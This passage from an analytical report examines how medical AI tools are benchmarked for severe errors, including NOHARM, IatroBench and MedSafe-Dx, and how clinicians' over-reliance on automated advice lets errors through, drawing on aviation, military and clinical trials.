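The December 2025 version tested 31 models. The best made about 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made about 40. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a plan that only reassures the patient and recommends no action. That plan resulted in 29 severe errors per 100 cases, fewer than some of the models made.

The reference does much worse if one counts the cases that contain a severe error instead of the errors themselves. It never recommends anything, so it cannot prescribe a dangerous drug, but it fails every patient who needed something essential. A weak model will help some of those patients and may make several severe errors with others. With ten invented cases, the two might compare like this:

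| | Reassurance only | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Misses one essential action in each of three cases | Makes two severe errors in each of two cases |
| Severe errors | 3 | 4 |
| Cases with a severe error | 3 | 2 |

The number of severe errors and the number of cases with such errors are both useful. A patient with two severe errors in their plan may be in more danger than a patient with one, but a hospital needs the number of cases to know how many patients could come to serious harm.

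### Results in 2026

The 2026 revision reports the share of cases with at least one severe error, and every AI system had a lower rate than the reference. AMBOSS, whose clinical search tool was among the systems tested, announced the results in *Independent benchmark* (2026). It gives a rate of 37 per cent for the reference and 2.9 per cent for its own tool, the lowest in the test. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report 8.9 per cent for the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and about 24.5 per cent for the worst, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

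The top of the range depends on which systems the researchers include. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports 24.6 per cent across 20 language models and four clinical tools, while a version of the paper that covers 28 language models reports 22.6 per cent. In both versions, omissions account for more than 80 per cent of severe errors. A doctor is less likely to notice an omission than wrong advice.

The results from the two versions of the benchmark do not show a trend, because the benchmark itself must have changed. The reference, which is to do nothing, went from 29 severe errors per 100 cases to severe errors in 37 per cent of cases. Under one scoring method, the number of cases with a severe error cannot exceed the number of severe errors, and doing nothing has not become any worse. A model's figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

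The number of tasks also overstates how much evidence there is. A model that fails one variant of a case tends to fail the others, and Wu and colleagues put the correlation at roughly 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to between 116 and 183 independent cases, using the standard formula 1,100/(1 + 10 × correlation). A severe-error rate of 2.9 per cent is then equivalent to three to five failures. That is enough to distinguish AMBOSS's tool from Llama 4 Maverick, but a hospital should not give much weight to a gap of one or two percentage points.

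A hospital cannot replace this kind of test with general measures of ability. Scores on other benchmarks explained about half the variation in severe-error rates across all the models, but only 9 per cent among the top half of models.

### The leaderboard and repeated tests

Developers can submit a system to ARISE, which runs the cases automatically and reviews the results by hand before publishing them. In July 2026, AMBOSS had the highest combined score, 86.15 per cent. In late November, the medical information company Medscape announced a score of 88.6 per cent for its Clarus model.

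*A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Doximity's assistant for doctors scored higher on the test than OpenEvidence's. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, objected to the test's method, saying that a rigorous study would not let AI systems "with perfect memories" ask for re-tests.

To guard against this problem, Wu and colleagues asked companies for connections that retained none of the test data. But a developer can learn from a poor result even if its system stores nothing, and ARISE has since made a dataset public. The more often companies test and adjust their products on the same 100 cases, the less reliable a high score is as a guide to how the products will perform on new patients. A hospital that buys a product based on a leaderboard should therefore also test it on cases of its own that the developer has never seen.

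### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians from across the United States. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- with ordinary resources such as internet searches and medical reference works, but no AI;
- with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, the strongest model at the time;
- with any resource they liked, including commercial clinical AI tools.

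The researchers scored the 606 plans the same way as the models' answers. Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians cannot easily explain the result.

The improvement was small, however, compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the best models working alone. Some physicians did not use the AI even when they could. Those who did usually sent a single message, and sending more messages was not associated with better plans. When the researchers read the conversations, they found many appropriate AI recommendations that physicians had left out of their plans.

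This looks like under-reliance, though the study probably overstates it. A physician typing a plan for a written case may leave out routine steps that they would take in the clinic. Consistent with this, a larger share of the physicians' errors than of the models' errors concerned counselling, such as telling a patient when to come back. The automated grader can also count an action as missing when the physician implied it but didn't state it. To find out how much of the effect is true under-reliance, researchers would have to ask the physicians why they left out each recommendation.

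Comparing physicians who used the AI with those who did not is less reliable than comparing the three conditions. The users scored much higher, but they chose to use it and may have been more diligent or had easier cases. This study also could not measure the opposite mistake, because that requires observing what people do with wrong advice.

If the best plan from any physician is used for each case, the physicians together match the best single model. The generalists therefore had most of the necessary knowledge as a group, although choosing the best plan in advance is much harder than recognising it from the specialists' ratings. This suggests that a benefit grade should compare AI with a colleague's second opinion as well as with a doctor working alone.

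### A second model as a safeguard

Wu and colleagues also tested whether one AI model can catch another's errors. They tried having a model revise its own answer, having a second model revise it, and having one model combine the answers of several others. Some combinations did worse than their strongest model alone, but scores and severe-error rates improved when the strongest model produced the final answer.

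A hospital might reduce errors by putting a strong model at the end of the chain, but that model would not be an independent defence. Most severe errors are omissions, so the reviewing model has to detect what is missing, which is the task the first model failed.

### Other studies that grade severity

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) describes how clinicians at the London company Tortus AI checked AI-written summaries of medical consultations against the transcripts. They looked for omissions and for hallucinations, meaning statements that the transcript did not support. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

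| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of the errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of the errors) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77 per cent of all major errors. A developer who counted errors without grading them would have spent a lot of time on omissions that did not matter, while one who checked only for hallucinations, the better-known fault of language models, would have missed most of the major errors.

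*IatroBench* (2026) scores omission and commission on separate scales, where zero means no harm. Average omission scores for six models ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, but four of the six averaged less than 0.5 for commission. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, so it would have appeared almost harmless in a test that looked only for dangerous statements. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, assigned the scores, and an Opus model also had the lowest omission score. That result deserves some caution because a model may be lenient towards answers that resemble its own.

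Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* covers a narrower decision. The model reads a summary of a synthetic patient and decides whether the patient needs prompt attention. It loses 7 points for missing a serious case completely and 1 point for a partial miss or a needless alarm. In the net-benefit formula, a penalty ratio of 7 to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 12.5 per cent. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* gives results for 900 patients and 20 models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, though its score was not clearly different from the next four. The small model Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, a lower score than it would have got by raising the alarm for every patient.

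Llama 4 Maverick's ranking depended heavily on the test. It came second in the first version of MedSafe-Dx, but it had the highest omission score in IatroBench and the worst severe-error rate among general-purpose models in NOHARM. Recognising that a patient needs urgent attention is only part of knowing what to do for them, so a hospital should choose a test that resembles the decision its tool will support.

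*No-Harm-Jury* cites an earlier experiment in which Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 13 per cent of 222 patients' questions. These rates are lower than the highest rate in NOHARM, but the studies used different questions, and "unsafe" is not the same as "potentially severe". The percentages therefore cannot show whether doctors' or patients' questions are riskier.

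### Applying the method to a nuclear plant

Engineers could grade a language model's reading of technical specifications in much the same way. These are the operating limits in a nuclear plant's licence, and they set out what operators must do, and how soon, when equipment fails. Suppose the specifications give the operator 72 hours to repair one of two emergency diesel generators, and require a check on the other one in the meantime. A model might make several mistakes:

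| Answer | Type of error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as seven days | Commission | The plant runs for four extra days with one generator |
| Leaves out the check on the second generator | Omission | Both generators may be out of service without anyone knowing |
| Gives the limit as 24 hours | Commission | The operator shuts down the reactor unnecessarily |

A test that only marked answers right or wrong would score all three mistakes the same. On a severity scale, the omission might rate highest because the plant could lose all emergency power. The overly strict limit would rate lower but above zero because an unnecessary shutdown costs money and places some demands on the plant's equipment.

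Nuclear graders would have one advantage over physicians, because the specifications answer many questions in writing. The graders would still need expert judgement to rate the consequences, and the rating could depend on the state of the plant. For example, leaving out the check is much more serious during a storm that threatens the grid than on a calm day.

### How far raters agree

Wu and colleagues report 95.5 per cent concordance among their physicians, meaning that the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5 per cent of the actions that physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant, but on NOHARM's scale they mean that leaving out the action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. Three physicians who all thought an action appropriate would therefore be concordant however much they disagreed about the severity.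 The figure measures agreement about what a doctor should do, and is little evidence of agreement about how harmful a mistake would be.

A stricter figure is more informative about severity. The ratings were almost identical for 84 per cent of actions, as when two physicians chose 8 and the third chose 9. If the physicians had chosen randomly among 7, 8 and 9, their ratings would have been that close 56 per cent of the time (15 of the 27 possible combinations), so they agreed on severity more often than they would have by chance. But a one-point difference is a whole level of severity, and between moderate and severe it triples the weight.

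The rule that severe ratings must be unanimous stops one alarmed physician from getting an error rated severe, but it can also hide errors that are severe. If each physician independently recognises a severe error 80 per cent of the time, all three will do so only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). Nearly half the severe errors would then be rated moderate.

Wu and colleagues also measured agreement on whether an answer contained a particular action, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.784 among physicians and 0.804 between the automated grader and the physicians. The grader can therefore replace a physician in matching answers to the list of actions, but these figures do not measure whether two physicians would give the same action the same severity.

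Clinicians seem to find it harder to agree on whole answers. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a ten-point evaluation tool, and even expert clinicians using it struggled to agree on whether AI health advice was acceptable. One likely reason is that a whole answer mixes good and bad advice, and each reader decides how much one mistake should count. NOHARM avoids this by having physicians rate one action at a time and using a formula to add up the ratings.

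High agreement can also result from removing the difficult cases. Cortico had reviewers classify 250 cases without seeing the classes that its scoring rules assigned. The rules failed three of the criteria that the company had set beforehand, mostly because of one group of cases. Cortico set that group aside and repeated the exercise with 250 new cases, and agreement on the class rose to 96.6 per cent. The company disclosed all of this, and dropping cases that nobody can classify reliably is defensible. But the result does not cover the ambiguous patients that a real clinic would still see.

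*No-Harm-Jury* proposes replacing physician graders with a panel of AI models, because physicians cannot keep up with the number of new models and answers. A panel would be much cheaper and probably more consistent, but if its models share a misconception, they will consistently give the wrong grade. Developers should still have physicians grade a random sample of the answers, particularly those that the panel grades as harmless.

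### From graded answers to harmed patients

Klaus and MacCarthy treat NOHARM's results as a warning to the millions of people who ask chatbots about their health. They say GPT-5.5's answers to health questions could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. That figure is correct for NOHARM's cases, but those are questions on which a primary-care doctor had already sought a specialist's help, written in a doctor's language. A question about a cold is easier, but someone who leaves out an important symptom may get worse advice than any doctor in the study would have. The benchmark cannot show which effect is larger. Wu and colleagues describe their rates as indicators for the selected cases, not as rates of real clinical events.

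Several things have to go wrong before bad advice injures a patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool omits an essential test from 10 per cent of its plans. The doctor orders the test anyway in four out of five of those cases, and a colleague notices the gap in half of the rest. One in 20 of the remaining patients comes to serious harm. The rate of serious harm is then 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05, or one patient in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than the tool's error rate on the benchmark. If doctors come to rely on the tool and order the missing test in only two out of five cases, the rate of serious harm triples, although the tool's benchmark score has not changed.

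The reference plan of doing nothing has similar limits. It looks dangerous in NOHARM partly because the researchers chose clinically significant cases in which a specialist had recommended something. Many patients who make an ordinary visit to a primary-care doctor need only reassurance. A tool that beats the reference also does not necessarily improve on current practice, since no hospital leaves such patients without care. The physicians who worked without AI are a better comparison.

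Written cases also differ from medical practice in ways that could make the advice look better or worse. A model in NOHARM cannot open the patient's chart or ask a question, but specialists had filled in missing details in some cases. The ratings partly reflect how academic hospitals practise. The cases come from outpatient care and are generally not urgent, so they provide little evidence about how the invented antibiotic tool would perform on a hospital ward, where a patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most comparisons of AI with doctors rely on simulated cases and likewise do not establish that the AI is safe or effective in real care.

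A benchmark of this size also cannot detect rare errors. By the formula given earlier, 100 independent cases without a severe error show only that the true rate is probably below 3 per cent. A tool that recommended penicillin to one allergic patient in every 1,000 cases would most likely pass all 100.

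## How over-reliance lets errors through

Bad advice causes harm only when someone acts on it. The user can notice the error before deciding, but a user who over-relies on the tool is less likely to do so than most grading schemes assume.

### From the advice to the action

Suppose the invented antibiotic tool recommends penicillin for a patient whose old notes mention an allergy that nobody copied to the hospital's allergy list. The ordering software cannot stop the order, so only the doctor can. This error of commission turns into harm in four steps:

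1. The recommendation appears before the doctor has read the notes.
2. The doctor searches less widely, because reading several pages of old notes seems less worthwhile with an answer already on the screen.
3. The doctor misses the contrary evidence or discounts it. They may never reach the page about the allergy, or they may read "rash after penicillin" and assume that the tool took it into account.
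4. The doctor orders the penicillin, and the patient has an allergic reaction.

A doctor who never opened the notes needs different help from one who explained the rash away. Moving the allergy to the top of the screen would help the first, but the second has already seen it and needs a reason to doubt the tool. Linda Skitka and colleagues, psychologists who studied automation in aviation, described both problems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes their conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to process all the information they have.

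An error of omission starts when the tool fails to warn of a problem. If it misses sepsis, the doctor may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the patient is stable and move on to the next one. Nobody looks for evidence of sepsis, so nobody has to discount any, and the patient is harmed because treatment never starts.

Some mammography software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a reader may take an unmarked area as cleared. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect prompts from the software made readers miss cancers they had identified without it.

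A long, competent list of hazards can make an omission harder to notice than having no list at all. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) considers engineers who review an AI-drafted hazard analysis. The draft's categories shape what the engineers think of, checking its entries takes up time they could spend looking for gaps, and they doubt any hazard they find that the AI did not mention. Siddique estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking what the AI wrote. The argument that these effects multiply is nonetheless sound.

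Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer working alone would find 70 per cent of the hazards that the draft leaves out. After reading the draft, she thinks of only 80 per cent as many, has time to follow up 60 per cent of those, and drops a tenth of the ones she follows up because the AI did not mention them. She now finds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 30 per cent, of the missing hazards. Each of the three effects is moderate, but together they reduce the number she finds by more than half.

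### Counting the errors that get through

Multiplying the earlier formula for uncaught errors by the number of decisions gives the number of errors that reach the patient or the plant:

Uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share not caught

Suppose a hospital can choose between two tools for 1,000 decisions:

| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Errors in the advice | 100 | 40 |
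| Share that users miss | 20% | 70% |
| Uncaught errors | 20 | 28 |

The second tool makes 60 per cent fewer errors than the first, but 40 per cent more errors get past its users. The first tool makes 2.5 times as many errors, and its users miss 20 per cent of them, so fewer errors get through with the second tool only if its users miss less than 2.5 × 20, or 50 per cent. Users might well miss a larger share of a better tool's errors, because they expect fewer of them and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

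Records from ordinary care can supply figures for the model. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) collected six months of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 31 Swedish primary care centres. Software had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms on each ECG. Specialists re-read all 988 and found that the software was wrong about 89. The doctor's own reading was on record for 77 of those, and in 36 of the 77 (47 per cent) the doctor had accepted the software's mistake. Twelve patients started unnecessary treatment with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

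None of the 12 had a major bleed, but this is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. At the rates Lindow and colleagues quote, 12 patients taking the drugs for a year would have, on average, about 0.3 to 0.5 major bleeds in total, so zero is the most likely number. The study also covers only errors of commission, because an ECG never entered the sample if the software missed an abnormal rhythm.

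The share of errors that users catch varies widely between settings. The Swedish doctors corrected 53 per cent of the errors, whereas doctors in two earlier hospital studies corrected 76 and 85 per cent. A hospital therefore cannot use another hospital's trial to estimate what share of errors its own doctors will catch.

The model's biggest gap is that it leaves out the errors people make without a tool. Suppose doctors working alone would get 150 of the 1,000 decisions wrong. With the first tool, they wrongly reject its advice in 5 per cent of the 900 cases where it is right, which adds 45 errors to the 20 uncaught ones. With the second tool, they trust good advice more and reject it in only 2 per cent of the 960 cases where it is right, which adds 19 errors to the 28 uncaught ones. The totals are 65 and 47, so both tools are better than no tool, and the second is better than the first even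 though more of its own errors get through.

Severity can reverse that result. If an uncaught tool error does, on average, more than 3.25 times as much harm as the other errors, the first tool is safer. This could happen if the tool's mistakes were ones that no doctor would make alone, such as a tenfold overdose.

Some uncaught errors would have happened without the AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. Taken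 at face value, these figures imply that about two-thirds of the matching errors made with the suggestion visible would have happened without it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, because the trial was small. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent.

### Cockpit simulations and early medical studies

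Researchers first measured these effects in flight simulators. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline crews an engine emergency with ambiguous evidence. Some crews had an electronic checklist that sensed the engines' condition automatically, and three-quarters of them shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of the crews that used a paper checklist. The experiment was small, but cockpit recordings showed that crews with more automation discussed less information before they acted, which helps to explain the result.

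In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire message while the engine's instruments stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, although pilots in the study said that such a message would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. The pilots also missed more than half of the automation failures that triggered no alert.

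A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick separated the two kinds of error more clearly. Students performed a simplified flying task with gauges that they knew to be fully reliable. Those who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97 per cent of events. Others also had an automated aid, and when it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The participants were students rather than pilots, but a lack of evidence cannot easily explain their errors, because the gauges showed the correct information.

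Similar results soon followed in medicine. In a 2003 trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues describe, trainee doctors read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. A correct interpretation raised their accuracy from 53 to 68 per cent, while an incorrect one lowered it from 57 to 48 per cent.

If the doctors gain 15 points when the software is right and lose 9 when it is wrong, it would raise their average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, the average would rise by 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 9 = 12.6 points. A tool can therefore easily pass a test of average accuracy while making doctors worse at the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones that matter for a consequence grade.

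### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers who want to measure over-reliance usually have to plant errors, because a good tool makes too few by itself. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

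| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the planted errors. The table probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the first-column figures above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

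Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) recruited hospital clinicians in 13 states to diagnose written cases in a larger US trial, reported in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. AI predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from models with a deliberate, systematic bias lowered it to 11.3 points below the unaided baseline, a loss more than twice as large as that gain.

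Training doctors to use language models does not protect them from the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

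The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the errors account for the whole gap, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger still. But the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it cannot show whether physicians with the flawed version did worse than they would have without AI.

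*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below the unaided level. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

These results largely answer Cooley's complaint that the FDA based its concern about automation bias on a single aerospace article. They are less useful for estimating how often physicians catch errors in practice. Planted errors made up 30 to 50 per cent of the advice in these trials, apart from the opening cases in the mammography study, and physicians may be more suspicious when errors are this frequent than when they meet one every few months. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can ask questions, order another test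 and change course the next day.

### When there is no time to check

Errors by the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, could kill people, and its crew had almost no time to check for them. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

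The crew looked for other evidence by sending a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. But a missile would not have replied either, so the silence seemed to confirm the system's classification. They had little other information because their communications equipment was still in transit. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

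Ten days later, a Patriot system also misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile, and the missiles fired at it killed the pilot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, while Patriot crews had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. When friendly flights so outnumber missiles, even very accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. If it had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time.

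The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced serious consequences whether they fired or waited, since waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, so it would be unfair to call them careless. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which helps only if operators also get more time or better information. Human review deserves almost no credit in a grade when the operator must decide within a minute and has no evidence that could distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile. The nuclear regulators' scheme would put such a system in region four, where nobody has time to verify the output.

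### Judging before seeing the advice

Where there is time, a hospital or plant can add safeguards that make the human check more effective. These safeguards do not change the consequence grade, because an allergic reaction is just as dangerous after a careful check. However, a safeguard that measurably reduces the share of errors users miss can lower the overall risk level and so reduce the evidence a regulator demands.

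One option is to have users record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice. They will already have searched the evidence by then, so the advice can't narrow their search. This should reduce errors of omission as well as commission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Similarly, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in a review of 52 studies of health professionals working with AI, people did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the person or the AI simply handed the case to the other.

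However, people can still abandon a judgement they have recorded. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians recorded an answer, then saw an AI answer with citations, and could change their minds. The results for all 736 decisions were:

| | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
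|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and the physicians corrected almost five mistakes for each new one they made. But they gave up the right answer in 17 (35 per cent) of the 48 decisions in which they had been right and the AI wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it could not measure how many more right answers the physicians would have lost if they had not recorded their own first.

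Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after giving their own. Physicians who saw it first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it second scored 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that most affect patients, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

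The trial shows that judging first can reduce the benefit of AI advice, but it does not show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. It contained no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians it assisted, so anyone who relied on it would do well. Even with mostly good advice, physicians who judged first and then consulted the AI lowered their score on those decisions in 12 cases, though they raised it in 52.

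A recorded first judgement therefore earns partial credit. It protects the search, gives reviewers a record of every change of mind, and seems to add little time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the average case took 688 seconds instead of 631. It does much less to protect the final decision, and a crew with one minute could not use it.

### Explanations and citations

Showing users why an AI's advice is wrong may not stop them from following it. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw biased predictions lost 11.3 points of accuracy without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations were images highlighting what the model had used, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed it relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density in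 patients over 80. Similarly, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

The best evidence in favour comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. A bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5 points, but neither gain was significant.

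The gain does not seem to have come from catching more of the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time if they saw the reasoning, and 30.6 per cent of the time if they saw little or no explanation. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The list of possible diagnoses did worst, with radiologists adopting a wrong first suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Radiologists may take a list of alternatives as evidence that someone has already considered them.

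Citations can mislead in the same way. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians after each AI answer whether the cited sources supported it. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported the AI. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, physicians who read the sources and judged them supportive were doing what careful users are supposed to do.

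*Trusting the Tool* proposes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, which would reconcile the mixed results. A user can confirm "Potassium 6.1 this morning" in seconds if it links to the laboratory report, but three paragraphs of plausible reasoning about a rare disease may take longer to check than making a fresh diagnosis. A tool should earn credit for its explanations only if the developer shows that users catch more planted errors with them than without them.

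### Displaying uncertainty

A tool can also warn users when its advice is more likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

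This trial is the most direct evidence that a display can reduce the damage from wrong advice, but the reduction could have come from the traffic light, the general accuracy figure, or both. Half of the advice was wrong, so the light had far more errors to flag than it would in normal use.

The display can do harm if its ratings are poor, because users may check less carefully when the light is green. Suppose a tool makes 40 errors and users without a light miss 20 of them. With a light, they miss 10 per cent of the errors it flags and 90 per cent of those it does not. If the light flags 32 of the errors, users miss about 10 (3.2 flagged and 7.2 unflagged). If it flags only 16, they miss about 23 (1.6 flagged and 21.6 unflagged), more than they would without a light. Three models that make the same mistake as the tool will give that mistake a green light.

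*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight, much as some physicians did in the NOHARM study. AI advice helped radiologists most when the AI was confident and they were not. Uncertain advice made their performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, suggests showing AI advice only when the doctor is unsure.

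A display of uncertainty deserves credit in proportion to the share of errors it flags in the setting where the tool is used. Because that share can be measured, this safeguard is easier to grade than most.

### Accountability and awareness

People may check more carefully if they know they will have to justify their decisions. In a laboratory experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. An organisation that holds nurses responsible for clearing alerts quickly should therefore not expect them to check the alerts more carefully.

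The evidence from professionals is weaker. In the 1998 cockpit study, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Clinicians and pilots are already accountable by law and professional custom. The Swedish doctors were responsible for their ECG readings and still accepted nearly half of the software's mistakes. Any published catch rate for working doctors already includes the effect of normal accountability, so counting accountability as an additional safeguard would credit the tool twice for the same effect.

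Awareness of the problem also has limited effect. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training in using AI, and its errors still lowered their scores by 14 points.

This is a problem for the awareness duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on working conditions there. They add that it is hard to prove bias in a particular decision when nobody knows the right answer. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least discourage providers from relying on a paragraph in the manual.

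### Independent verification

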